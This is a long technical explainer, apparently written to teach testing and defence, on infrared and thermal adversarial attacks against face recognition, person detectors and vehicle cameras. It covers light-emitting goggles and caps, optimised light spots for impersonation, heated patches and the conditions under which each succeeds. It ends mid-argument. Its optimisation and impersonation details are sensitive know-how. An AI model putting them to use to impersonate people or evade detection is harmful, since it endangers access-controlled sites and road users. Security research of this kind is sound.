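# Infrared and thermal attacks on cameras and detectors: how they work, how to test for them and how to defend against them

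## Infrared bands, recognition software and the vocabulary of attacks

Infrared and thermal attacks make image-recognition software fail by changing what a camera records outside the range of human sight. Infrared radiation has longer wavelengths than red light. Ordinary camera sensors respond to some of it, and night-vision cameras and many face-login systems depend on it. Thermal cameras form their whole image from the longer infrared waves that warm bodies give off. An attacker can add light that bystanders do not notice, or change the pattern of heat that software uses to find a person. Since 2012 researchers have used both methods against face recognition, person detectors and vehicle camera systems, with tools including lights on glasses and caps, lasers, heated boards and clothing. Whether a system can fail this way depends partly on which wavelengths reach its sensor and partly on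 how its software processes the image.

### Three bands of light

People see light with wavelengths from about 380 to 780 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Near infrared, which has no sharp boundary with visible light, runs from roughly 750 to 1,400 nanometres. Ordinary silicon camera sensors respond to it up to about 1,000 nanometres unless an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor blocks it. Thermal infrared has much longer wavelengths, about 8 to 14 micrometres (8,000 to 14,000 nanometres). Definitions of the bands vary across the literature. Anghelone, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Visible*, a survey of face recognition across spectral bands, note that the standard ISO 20473 extends near infrared to 3 micrometres, whereas the International Commission on Illumination ends its first infrared band at 1.4.

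The most important difference between near and thermal infrared here is the source of the radiation. Near infrared in a picture of a face is almost all light from the sun, a lamp or the camera's own light source, reflected by the face. Thermal infrared comes mostly from the object itself. The review *Infrared face recognition* (2014) plots the ideal emission of a human body at 305 kelvin (32 °C). The curve is practically zero in near infrared, and most of the energy is in the long-wave thermal band. According to Planck's law, the formula behind that curve, emission at 0.9 micrometres is about fifteen orders of magnitude below the peak near 9.5 micrometres.

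A near-infrared photograph needs illumination and looks much like a black-and-white portrait, while a thermal image needs no lamp and depends on temperature and on emissivity (how strongly a surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter). Anghelone and colleagues compared images of one person using a structural similarity score, where 1 means identical images. The visible portrait scored 0.479 against the near-infrared image and 0.251 against the thermal one. One face is weak evidence, but the order matches what the physics predicts. Because thermal cameras don't rely on illumination, a lamp that floods a night-vision camera leaves a thermal camera's image nearly unchanged, apart from the lamp's own warmth. A successful attack on one kind of camera is therefore usually no evidence that the other is vulnerable.

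### From a photograph to a name

Face recognition software works in several steps, and an attack can disrupt it at more than one of them. A face detector searches the frame and returns the position of each face, or nothing if it finds none. A landmark model then locates fixed points such as the eyes, nose and mouth, which the software uses to crop, turn and scale the face into a standard position. Next, a neural network converts the aligned picture into an embedding, which is a vector, or list, of perhaps 128 or 512 numbers. The network is trained to place embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people far apart. Finally, the software measures the distance between the new embedding and a stored one and compares it with a threshold.

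A phone that checks its owner's face does verification. It accepts a photograph $x$ if $d(f(x), f(y)) \le \tau$, where $y$ is the owner's stored photograph, $f$ gives a photograph's embedding, $d$ is the distance and $\tau$ is the threshold. A camera that looks up a passer-by in a database does identification. It finds the nearest enrolled face and reports that person's name if the distance is within $\tau$, and otherwise reports an unknown person. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, a study of an infrared-laser attack on such systems, that the threshold follows from a preset false acceptance rate, the share of wrong matches that the designer tolerates. A stricter threshold makes it harder to pass as someone else but easier to avoid being recognised, so no setting protects against both.

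The published accuracy of these systems is very high. *Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) cites 99.63% for FaceNet, an embedding network that Google built in 2015, on a standard test set called Labeled Faces in the Wild. But the people photographed in that test set were not trying to defeat the software.

### Person detectors and average precision

A person detector has the simpler task of determining whether and where a person appears in an image. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes YOLOv2, a detector widely used at the time. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original and proposes five boxes in every grid cell, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. Each box has a position, a width and height, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object)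 and a score for every class, such as person or car. The software keeps only the boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold. A person therefore goes undetected if every box around them falls below the threshold, even if they don't look like empty background.

Scoring a detector takes a little more machinery. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, give the usual recipe. A box counts as a true positive if it overlaps a real person well enough, typically when the area that the two boxes share is more than half of the area that they cover together. Any other box is a false positive, and a person without a box is a false negative. With $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ for the counts,

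$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

If ten people are in view and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.6. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold usually finds more people but adds more false boxes. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision, or AP. Face detectors are also scored by AP.

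AP is convenient for comparing detectors, but an installed camera runs at one threshold, and a fall in AP does not translate directly into a number of missed people. Thys and colleagues therefore also reported recall at a fixed working threshold of 0.4. When they digitally pasted a computed patch onto people in test photographs, the detector still found 26.46% of those it had found without the patch. With a patch of random noise instead, it found 87.14%, so most of the loss in detections came from the pattern rather than from the presence of a square on the body. They also filmed a printed version of the patch but did not count the results.

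### Adversarial examples

The patch is a descendant of an older discovery. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change an image so slightly that people hardly noticed, and a network that had classified it correctly would then get it wrong. They called such inputs adversarial examples. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$ that the attacker wants, the problem is

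$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The goal is to find the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong label $l$ and still leaves a valid image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the network's loss, which shrinks as the output approaches $l$.

Computed changes caused far more errors than random noise in tests on small networks for handwritten digits. Computed changes with an average size of 0.058 to 0.14 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 3.1% to 22.7% of images, depending on the network. Some of the computed examples also worked on networks other than the ones they were computed for, with error rates from 2% to 87%.

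Attacks on face recognition alter the distance between embeddings instead of a label. Zhou and colleagues minimise the distance between the embedding of the attacker's altered photograph and that of the victim. In theory, the attack succeeds once this distance drops below the threshold $\tau$.

### From pixels to physical objects

Szegedy and colleagues could edit every pixel. Someone standing in front of a camera cannot, and has only a carrier, the physical thing that delivers the attack, such as a lamp, a patch or a jacket. The search therefore has to shrink to images that the carrier can produce. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered image as

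$$x^{adv} = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot p,$$

where the mask $M$ is 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is the pattern on the patch. Only $p$ is open to optimisation. Light behaves a little differently, since it adds to what is already there. Zhou and colleagues modelled each infrared light spot on a face as a function $m(r_i)$ of a few parameters (position, size and strength) and searched over those parameters alone:

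$$\min_{r_1, r_2, \ldots} \; J\Big(f\big(x+\textstyle\sum_i m(r_i)\big),\, f(y)\Big),$$

with $y$ the victim's photograph and $J$ the distance between embeddings. Any solution is then something that real lamps can at least approximate.

Limiting a patch to patterns that can be made with heat weakens the attack modestly. *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared two patches in simulation. With every pixel free to vary, the patch reduced the detector's average precision (AP) by 74.57%, but its grey speckle pattern would be hard to reproduce with heat. A patch limited to blurred warm spots, which an attacker could build, had nearly 1,000 times fewer parameters to adjust and reduced AP by 64.12%.

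There remains everything that happens between the carrier and the software: distance, angle, lighting, sensor noise. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, noted that ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after minor changes of this kind, and proposed a remedy called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$ (turns, shifts, changes of brightness and so on) and optimises the average result over it:

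$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big].$$

Here $P(y_t \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label $y_t$ after the transformation, $d$ is now the visible difference between the altered and the original object, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts. At every step the computer draws new random transformations and adjusts the image to improve its average result across them. To attack a person detector, Zhu and colleagues used the same idea but minimised the objectness score, averaged over transformations and many different pedestrians, so that one pattern would work for anyone.

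Athalye and colleagues tested their method on solid objects by 3D-printing a turtle with a texture computed to pass as a rifle and photographing it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 photographs as a rifle, 16 as another wrong class and 2 as a turtle. A baseball textured to pass as an espresso did less well, with 59 photographs labelled as espresso, 31 as another wrong class and 10 correctly. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that $T$ only approximates the real world, and found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change. It therefore helps to check what $T$ contained when reading an attack paper. Thys and colleagues used rotations of the patch by up to 20 degrees and changes of scale, noise, brightness and contrast, so there is little reason to expect their patch to work against a camera that films the person at a steep angle.

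### What the attacker wants

Attacks on face recognition have three possible goals. In denial of detection, the software finds no face at all. In dodging, it finds a face but does not match it to the right person. In impersonation, it matches the face to somebody else, either a chosen person (targeted) or anyone enrolled (untargeted). Researchers use these terms loosely. Zhou and colleagues called it dodging when their light made the landmark step fail. Wang, Liu and colleagues object that this is denial of detection, which they consider easier to achieve.

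Denial only has to disrupt an early step in the pipeline, and enough stray light can do that without any optimisation. Dodging has to leave the face clear enough for the detector and the landmark model to work, while moving the embedding more than $\tau$ away from the owner's in any direction. Targeted impersonation has to bring the embedding within $\tau$ of one particular vector, which is a small region of a very large space. Untargeted impersonation is easier because any enrolled face will do, and a large database contains more of them.

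Hiding a face from detection is the easiest attack, but often the least useful. Wang, Liu and colleagues give the example of gates at stadiums, exhibition halls and government buildings that open only when the camera detects a person who is not on a blacklist. The gate stays closed for somebody whose face is undetectable, but it opens for somebody who dodges, meaning that the software detects their face and fails to match it. A phone or a staff entrance stays locked in both cases, so only impersonation works there. Both attacks work against automated searches of recorded video, because the results omit faces that the software missed as well as faces that it failed to match. A tester should therefore find out early what the system does when it detects nobody.

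Attacks on person detectors usually aim for denial, but a missed box in one frame may not matter much. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) stress that many installations also run a tracker, software that links detections from frame to frame, which may recover the person a moment later. Attacks on the tracker instead make the system keep following someone under the wrong identity.

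### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model and can compute exactly how each change to the image affects the output. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. In a black-box attack, the attacker learns about the model only through its outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge, but individual papers define the categories differently. For Wang, Liu and colleagues, a grey-box attacker knows the database of enrolled faces but not the neural networks, and a black-box attacker has no prior knowledge of either. In the survey by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, a black-box attacker can submit images and observe the outputs, which is a considerable advantage over having only one attempt to get through a door.

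Zhou and colleagues argue that the white-box case is quite realistic, because application developers rarely train their own face models and tend to install well-known ones with published weights. The survey calls the white-box assumption often impractical. Each view can be true of different products, and a system's owner can usually determine which applies. Attackers without access to the model typically compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. It does not always do so. Thys and colleagues report that their patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a completely different architecture.

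### From glasses to thermal detectors

The field began with a privacy device. A group under Yamada fitted near-infrared lights to a pair of glasses so that face detectors would not find the wearer, work that *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light* (Frearson and Nguyen, 2020) dates to 2012. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues moved the lights to the peak of a cap, pointed them at the wearer's face and calculated how to light it so that the wearer could impersonate someone else. Attacks on thermal cameras came later. In 2021 Zhu and colleagues held a board of small warm bulbs in front of a pedestrian, which they believed was the first physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector. Powered heat sources are awkward to carry and control, and *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes how later work moved towards passive patterns of blocks, curves and grids, which need no electricity.

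## Checking which infrared light a camera records

All these attacks depended on the camera recording the light or heat involved, so the first thing to find out about an installed camera is which bands it records. Whether it records near infrared depends on its sensor, any filter in front of the sensor and sometimes the time of day.

### Why silicon sensors respond beyond red

A camera sensor turns light into electric charge. A photon, the smallest unit of light, can free an electron in silicon only if its energy exceeds a threshold of about 1.12 electronvolts (eV). Photon energy falls as wavelength grows:

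$$E = \frac{hc}{\lambda} \approx \frac{1240}{\lambda\ \text{in nanometres}}\ \text{eV}.$$

Silicon detects a photon only if it carries at least about 1.1 eV. Red light at 700 nanometres has 1.77 eV per photon and near infrared at 850 nanometres has 1.46 eV, so silicon responds to both. Photon energy drops to the threshold at about 1,100 nanometres, but the response fades earlier, at around 1,000, because silicon absorbs the longest of these waves weakly and many photons pass straight through the thin light-sensitive layer. A photon of body heat at 10 micrometres carries 0.124 eV, about a ninth of the threshold, so an ordinary camera never records body heat, even in complete darkness. Thermal cameras use other detectors, commonly an array of tiny elements that warm slightly under the incoming radiation.

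A sensor's quantum efficiency is the share of photons it converts into charge. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026), a study that used a spinning infrared display in front of traffic signs, reports that typical sensors respond to near-infrared light from 780 to 1,000 nanometres. Colour sensors typically have a second, smaller efficiency peak between about 800 and 900 nanometres. The exact curve differs between sensors, and the manufacturer's data sheet usually includes it.

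Each pixel of a colour sensor sits under a red, green or blue filter. The dyes in these filters separate visible colours well, but they let much of the near infrared through, so all three kinds of pixel respond to it. The camera's software cannot distinguish this response from the response to visible light, so infrared light appears as a colour in the picture.

### Purple, magenta or red

Infrared light often looks purple in a camera's pictures. Zhou and colleagues photographed a person with and without an 850-nanometre light spot on the face and subtracted one picture from the other. In the lit area the red channel rose by 0.0852 (29% of the total rise), green by 0.0533 (18%) and blue by 0.1521 (52%), a mixture that looks light purple. They used this fixed ratio for every light spot they simulated. The ratio comes from one pair of photographs, and the sensor curve they printed to explain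 the effect came from an answer on Quora.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, found a different shift when they shone infrared light on traffic signs. The red channel changed most, and green and blue changed less. They modelled each channel $c$ of the lit image as

$$IR_c = VIS_c + \rho_c \, VIS_r,$$

where $VIS_c$ is the channel's value under ordinary light, $VIS_r$ is the value of the red channel, and $\rho_c$ is a factor measured separately for each channel and each level of surrounding light. The formula treats a surface that reflects a lot of red light as one that also reflects a lot of infrared.

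Kühr and colleagues saw magenta on the Sony IMX708, a sensor that Zimmer and colleagues also used. The difference in results may come from the wavelength, since Zimmer and colleagues used an 808-nanometre lamp in their physical experiments and Kühr and colleagues used 860-nanometre light. On many colour sensors, the red filter already passes light strongly just beyond visible red, while the green and blue filters reach similar transmission only at somewhat longer wavelengths. The infrared-laser study by Wang, Liu and colleagues is consistent with this, because its 685- and 785-nanometre diodes raised the red channel. But these results come from four different set-ups, so variation in white balance, which multiplies each channel by its own factor, could explain part of the difference.

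A tester who looks only for purple spots could therefore miss an attack at 808 nanometres. The effect also prevents attackers from choosing the colour freely, and Kühr and colleagues note that their infrared display was mostly limited to attacks based on shape.

### Filters in front of the sensor

Camera makers deal with this unwanted colour by placing an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor. Kühr and colleagues photographed the same display with the same model of sensor, with and without such a filter. The pattern was plainly visible without the filter. Adding the filter removed the pattern and made the whole picture look darker, because it also blocked the infrared reflections. The section on countermeasures covers how well filters work as a defence and their drawbacks.

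Cameras fall into four groups:

- **Fixed filter.** The filter stays in place permanently. This is the usual design for cameras that have to get colours right, such as the high-end cameras that Zhou and colleagues mention.
- **Movable filter.** A small motor takes the filter out of the light path when the scene gets dark, and the picture usually changes to black and white. Many security cameras work this way and switch on their own infrared lamps at the same time.
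- **No filter.** The sensor records near infrared day and night. Some vehicle cameras belong here.
- **Thermal.** The detector records 8 to 14 micrometres, and an infrared-cut filter has no bearing on it.

Zimmer and colleagues point to new sensor designs that promise accurate daytime colours without an infrared-blocking filter while remaining sensitive to infrared at night. Knowing that a camera has a filter is not enough to tell which infrared light it records, because filters differ in the wavelength at which they start to block and in how much light they let through beyond it. A strong infrared source close to the lens may still register on a filtered camera.

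If the specification doesn't list the wavelengths a camera records, a television remote control provides a quick test. Most remotes flash at about 940 nanometres. If the recorded picture shows a flash when somebody presses a button in front of the lens, near infrared is reaching the sensor. The absence of a flash is weaker evidence that the camera blocks near infrared, because silicon responds less at 940 than at 850 nanometres and a partly blocking filter might hide the remote but not a stronger lamp. The test has to be done in both normal light and the dark, since a camera with a movable filter will give different results. It should also use the images that the recognition software receives, because a preview on a monitor may come from a different camera in the same housing.

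### Phones, laptops, security cameras and vehicles

The best-known survey of consumer devices takes up a few lines in a 2018 paper by Zhou and colleagues. They tested the cameras of all the laptops and phones around them, including the front camera of an iPhone 6s and the built-in camera of a MacBook Pro, and found every one sensitive to infrared. They didn't report how many devices they tested, how sensitive each was or what light they used, so readers can't tell a camera with no infrared filter from one with a leaky filter and a bright lamp nearby. The iPhone 6s went on sale in 2015, so its result is not a reliable guide to current phones. A current phone may also have a separate infrared camera for face login, which records near infrared by design even if the ordinary front camera blocks it.

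Zhou and colleagues point out that surveillance cameras need infrared to see at night, so a permanent infrared-blocking filter would defeat their purpose. That is a good reason to expect these cameras to record infrared after dark. The argument doesn't cover the daytime, when a movable filter is normally in place, or cameras that rely on street lighting and keep their filter in.

Recent work has focused on vehicle cameras. *Invisible Reflections* (2024), by Sato and colleagues, studies infrared laser light on traffic signs, whose reflections are invisible to people but recorded by vehicle cameras without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues state that most modern vehicles lack such filters and name the Tesla Model 3, citing publications from 2021 and 2023. They also list systems by Mobileye and Mercedes as sensitive to near infrared. According to them, vehicles lack the filters because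 filters add cost, worsen vision in low light and weaken detection of lane markings.

These claims are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Zimmer and colleagues tested two separate camera modules, one sold for hobby computers without a filter and one with a sensor type found in automotive products, but did not test a car's built-in cameras. Kühr and colleagues also used a separate module and explicitly excluded tests on commercial vehicles. Manufacturers can change camera hardware between model years, so an assessor should examine the particular car in question. Kühr and colleagues assume that an attacker could learn whether a filter is present from public sources or from a reference camera of the same type, and an assessor can do the same.

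### Why surrounding light matters

An unfiltered camera can still be hard to disturb in a bright place. Daylight contains plenty of near infrared as well as visible light, and the camera shortens its exposure as the scene gets brighter. A simple model makes the effect clear. Let $A$ be the sensor's response to the visible light in the scene, $N$ its response to the near infrared already there, $L$ its response to the attacker's added light, and $T$ the fraction of near infrared that passes the filter. The contrast of the added light is then

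$$C = \frac{T L}{A + T N}.$$

With a good filter, $T$ is close to zero and so is $C$, whichever lamp is used. Without a filter, $T$ is 1, and if $A = 2$, $N = 1$ and $L = 1$, the added light raises the signal by a third. If the scene becomes ten times brighter and the lamp stays the same, the rise is about 3%.

Zimmer and colleagues measured this decline on traffic signs between 100 and 6,000 lux (lux measures how much light falls on a surface). In early trials, their attack worked up to 300 lux with an 850-nanometre lamp. A stronger 808-nanometre lamp extended that to 1,100 lux. In simulation, they could make a classifier read 96.1% of speed-limit signs as the lowest limit at 10 lux and about 92% at 2,000, but only 41% or less by 5,000. Direct midday sun reaches roughly 100,000 lux, so their physical results cover only dim and moderate light, up to around 1% of full sun. Headlights made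 little difference in their tests. European rules limit the light from a dipped beam on a sign two metres high to about 22 lux at a distance of nine metres.

Lux measures only light that the human eye responds to. An indoor scene under LED lamps and an outdoor scene can both measure 1,000 lux, but the outdoor one contains far more near infrared, so $N$ is larger and the attacker's contrast lower. Zimmer and colleagues tested at about 1,000 lux, both in a basement lit by video lamps and in a car park. In the basement, every perturbation worked with the main camera in its default position, though some failed from other positions or with a second camera. In the car park, the success rates of two of the five attack types dropped to 90% and 80%. Each type had ten perturbations, so these drops represent one and two failures, too few to attribute to daylight with any confidence. A test report should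 still record the kind of lighting along with the lux value.

Bright light can also defeat an attack through timing. The display that Kühr and colleagues built is a spinning bar of infrared lights that draws a complete pattern only over a full turn. For the camera to capture the pattern, its exposure time must satisfy

$$t_{exp} \ge \frac{1}{f_{rot}},$$

where $f_{rot}$ is the number of turns per second. At 50 turns per second, the exposure has to last at least 20 milliseconds, and in bright daylight cameras use much shorter ones. Kühr and colleagues therefore ran no tests in bright daylight and described the attack as one for dawn or night.

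Infrared attacks are easier at night because there is less competing light, the camera lengthens its exposure or amplifies its signal, and any movable infrared-blocking filter is out of the way. A camera that passes a test at noon can therefore fail it at midnight, and the midnight result is the relevant one for an entrance or car park that people use after dark.

### Invisible to whom?

Papers on these attacks call their light invisible, usually without testing it on observers. Wang, Liu and colleagues put the limit of vision at 700 nanometres, and Kühr and colleagues put it at about 760. The eye's sensitivity falls steeply through deep red but has no sharp cut-off, so a source just past either limit can still be visible if it is bright enough and the surroundings are dark.

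Zhou and colleagues describe both 850- and 940-nanometre light as invisible, which is probably right for light reflected from a face. But anybody who looks straight at an 850-nanometre security lamp in the dark can usually see a faint red glow, while a 940-nanometre lamp shows practically none. However, Zhou and colleagues noticed that 940-nanometre light appeared darker on camera at the same power.

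Wang, Liu and colleagues list two laser diodes as infrared, but one emits at 685 nanometres, which is visible light by their own figure of 700. An observer in the beam would see deep red, because the eye still has about 1% of its peak sensitivity at that wavelength, which is enough to see a laser. An infrared-cut filter has to pass visible red, so depending on where it starts to block, it may let some 685-nanometre light through while it stops light at 785 or 850. The paper's preliminary dodging test used the 785-nanometre diode, so its result is unaffected, but an attack using the 685-nanometre diode would be a visible-light attack.

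Someone watching the camera's picture can see infrared light that bystanders can't. Zhou and colleagues assume that the police search recorded video with face recognition software and don't watch it themselves, because an operator could notice purple spots on a face. In a car, the driver looks at the road and never sees the camera's image. *Invisible Reflections* stresses this advantage over stickers and visible projections, which an alert driver may spot in time to take over. The equipment itself can also be visible. The lenses on the cap built by Zhou and colleagues were tiny and nearly transparent, but they could be seen from nearby.

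### Which attacks can affect which camera

The table lists what is physically possible for each type of camera. Whether an attack works also depends on the software behind the camera.

| Camera type | Near infrared recorded | Attacks that can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera with a fixed infrared-cut filter | Little or none, day and night | Visible patterns and visible light, possibly including deep-red lasers; near-infrared light only if the filter leaks |
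| Day-night camera with a movable filter | Little by day, strongly at night | By day, as for a fixed filter; at night, near-infrared light on a face or into the lens, and materials that reflect the camera's own lamps unusually |
| Colour camera without a filter, including some vehicle cameras | Always | Near-infrared light on faces, on traffic signs or into the lens, weakening as the scene brightens; visible attacks |
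| Near-infrared camera with its own illumination, such as for face login | Always, by design | Added near-infrared light; materials or objects that change how its own light is reflected |
| Thermal camera | None | Warm or cool patches, and clothing or coverings that change apparent temperature |

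## Shining near-infrared light on a face or into the camera

A person can add light to the picture from a camera that records near infrared by shining it on their face or into the lens. Light on the skin reflects into the camera and changes how the face looks, while light aimed at the lens appears as glare over the face. Researchers built attacks of both kinds between 2012 and 2024. They measured some success rates with people in front of real cameras and others in computer simulation, and later accounts often mix the two.

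### Glasses that hide a face

In December 2012, Japan's National Institute of Informatics (2012) announced the infrared-lit glasses (actually goggles) from Yamada's group as protection for people who appear in strangers' photographs. It cited a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which researchers identified almost a third of the participants by comparing their pictures with photographs on social networks. The goggles were meant to prevent this by keeping software from detecting the wearer's face.

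Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen (2013), in *Privacy Visor*, explain how. They aimed at the Viola-Jones method, the most common face detector of the time, which slides a window over the picture and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it. Each comparison, called a Haar-like feature, has the value

$$h(r_1,r_2)=s(r_1)-s(r_2),$$

where $s(r_1)$ is the average brightness of an area that is usually light in a face and $s(r_2)$ that of an area that is usually dark. Suppose the cheeks average 110 and the eye region 60. The difference is 50, and the window passes if the threshold is 20. If infrared light lifts the eye region to 105, the difference drops to 5 and the comparison fails. The detector groups many such comparisons into stages, 20 of them in the version that Yamada and colleagues tested, and discards a window as soon as it fails one stage. Even then it reports a face only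 if at least two neighbouring windows pass.

Yamada and colleagues mapped the light and dark areas that the detector uses to find a face. Lamps can only brighten a picture, so the team put them on the dark areas, around the eyes and along the nose.

They photographed ten people with one compact camera in a room lit at 67.5 lux, from the front and at 10 and 20 degrees to the side, at distances from 1 to 20 metres. With no goggles, or with the goggles on and the lights off, the detector found every face closer than 16 metres from the front and closer than 11 metres at 20 degrees. With the lights on, it found none at any distance or angle. The unlit goggles are a better control than many later papers have. Dark lenses alone don't have this effect either. *Privacy Protection Techniques Using Differences in Human and Device Sensitivity* (Echizen, 2012) reports that Google's photo software Picasa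 recognised a person in all five kinds of sunglasses tested.

The small lamps still worked at 20 metres because the amount of lamp light that enters the lens and the number of pixels that the face covers both fall with the square of the distance. The added light per pixel of face therefore stays about the same, and moving the camera back doesn't help the detector. Brighter surroundings do help, because at 1,000 lux of the same kind of light, the scene is about 15 times brighter than in that room and the lamps add about a fifteenth as much contrast. Nobody tested the goggles in those conditions, or at angles beyond 20 degrees, where Yamada and colleagues thought that face detection became difficult anyway. That was a fair assumption for the software of 2012, but current detectors find faces in profile, and lamps that point forwards send little light to the side.

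For their 2024 laser study, Wang, Liu and colleagues ran two neural-network detectors, MTCNN and RetinaFace, on the attack pictures from the goggles paper, and both located the faces correctly. The test was small, used pictures copied from a printed paper rather than the original photographs, and can't rule out that stronger lamps would defeat these detectors. But the goggles worked because one detector relied on a fixed set of brightness comparisons, a known weakness that networks trained on many badly lit and partly covered faces don't share. The 2012 result is therefore not evidence that a system installed in the last few years is vulnerable.

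Echizen's group later replaced the lamps with a semitransparent white sheet, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. The sheet needs no power and makes the eyes and nose look brighter than the cheeks. It works with ordinary light, so an infrared-cut filter would not stop it, though it targets the same brightness pattern as the lamps did.

### Light spots that imitate another face

The cap that Zhou and colleagues built in 2018 shone light on the wearer's face. They considered this a different principle from that of the goggles, which interfere with the camera's sensor. It also let them control the position, size and brightness of each spot of light.

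They treated each spot as a round blob that is brightest in the centre and fades outwards along a bell curve. In standard notation the brightness that spot $i$ adds at pixel $(u,v)$ is

$$b_i(u,v)=s_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-p_i)^2+(v-q_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

with centre $(p_i,q_i)$, size $\sigma_i$ and strength $s_i$. (The formula printed in the paper differs slightly and would give flatter spots with sharper edges.) The program adds up the spots, tints the sum with the fixed purple ratio described in the previous section, multiplies it by an overall strength and adds it to the attacker's photograph. With five spots that makes 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 numbers to adjust, against many thousands of pixel values in an unrestricted attack. Each step of the search took half a second on a desktop computer, and the program made at most 400 steps.

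The target was FaceNet. Zhou and colleagues measured the squared distance between two of its embeddings and set the threshold at 1.242. FaceNet embeddings all have length 1, so the squared distance depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$d = 2-2\cos\theta.$$

It runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones, and the threshold corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

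For the large simulation they took photographs of three people as attackers and the pictures in the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection as victims. On average the computed light spots reduced the distance by 0.2294, 0.2277 and 0.2302 for the three attackers. This makes it easy to work out who can pass as whom. An attack succeeds if the starting distance $d_0$ minus the drop $\Delta$ is no greater than the threshold:

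$$d_0-\Delta\le\tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_0\le 1.242+0.23\approx 1.47.$$

Zhou and colleagues put the practical limit a little lower, at about 1.45. An attacker who starts at 1.35 from the victim ends at about 1.12 and gets in, while one who starts at 1.60 ends at 1.37 and is rejected. The light moves the embedding about 7 degrees nearer to the victim's, which is enough only for pairs who were already near the threshold. Lowering the threshold lowers the limit by the same amount. At a threshold of 1.10, the limit would be about 1.33, but the system would reject more legitimate users.

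The average hides a lot of variation, however. The table sets the simulated success rates beside the drop that each group needed.

| Starting distance | Drop needed | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.242 to 1.40 | up to 0.158 | 74.73% | 75.97% | 73.09% |
| 1.40 to 1.55 | 0.158 to 0.308 | 48.07% | 46.82% | 46.76% |
| 1.55 to 1.70 | 0.308 to 0.458 | 14.17% | 19.03% | 19.45% |

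The middle group fits the rule well: its midpoint requires a drop of 0.233, almost exactly the average, and about half of the attempts worked. In the nearest group, a drop of 0.158 was always enough, but about a quarter of the attempts failed, so the search achieved much less than the average drop for those pairs. In the farthest group, the drop exceeded 0.308 for at least one pair in seven. The starting distance is a useful guide to risk, but it doesn't determine whether an attack will succeed for a particular pair of faces.

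Zhou and colleagues left out victims whose face-recognition distance from the attacker was below 1.242, whom the attacker could impersonate without any light. They also left out victims at distances above 1.7, arguing that the attacker should send somebody who looks more like the victim, as a group of attackers could.

### Four victims and the "over 70%"

The abstract of the 2018 paper gives a success rate of over 70%, a figure that has been widely repeated. It is the share of cases in which the computer found a suitable set of light spots for the victims most similar to the attacker. For less similar victims, the share was 14% to 48%. These tests used no camera or lamp. The paper's conclusion does state that attacker and victim must have "some similarity".

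Accounts of the result tend to omit this condition. The technology site Digital Trends reported that the researchers fooled cameras "with more than 70 percent accuracy" in a demonstration. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists the attack in a comparison table with a rate of more than 77% on "real faces". Both details are wrong, because the faces were photographs and the highest rate Zhou and colleagues reported for any group was 75.97%.

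The physical test was much smaller, with one volunteer wearing the device. The researchers randomly picked four victims from the easiest group, those with a starting distance between 1.242 and 1.4, and the volunteer got below the threshold with all four. Four successes don't establish a high success rate, because a true rate of only 47% would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

The volunteer also had a live display of his distance to the victim, which a real attacker at a door would lack. The display requires a copy of the target's own network. Setting the lights by eye hardly reduced the distance. Adjusting them to match the computed picture took about five minutes, and in one case that still wasn't enough. The display let him get the distance low enough by moving the lights in whichever direction reduced it. Sometimes he reached a lower distance than the computer had predicted,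 so the round, flat spots in the simulation only approximate light on a real face. Zhou and colleagues did not report whether a match survived once the wearer turned his head or walked up to a different camera.

They argued that attackers could do without the copy, by estimating how the distance changes when they alter one number slightly:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\approx\frac{f(x_0+\Delta x)-f(x_0)}{\Delta x}.$$

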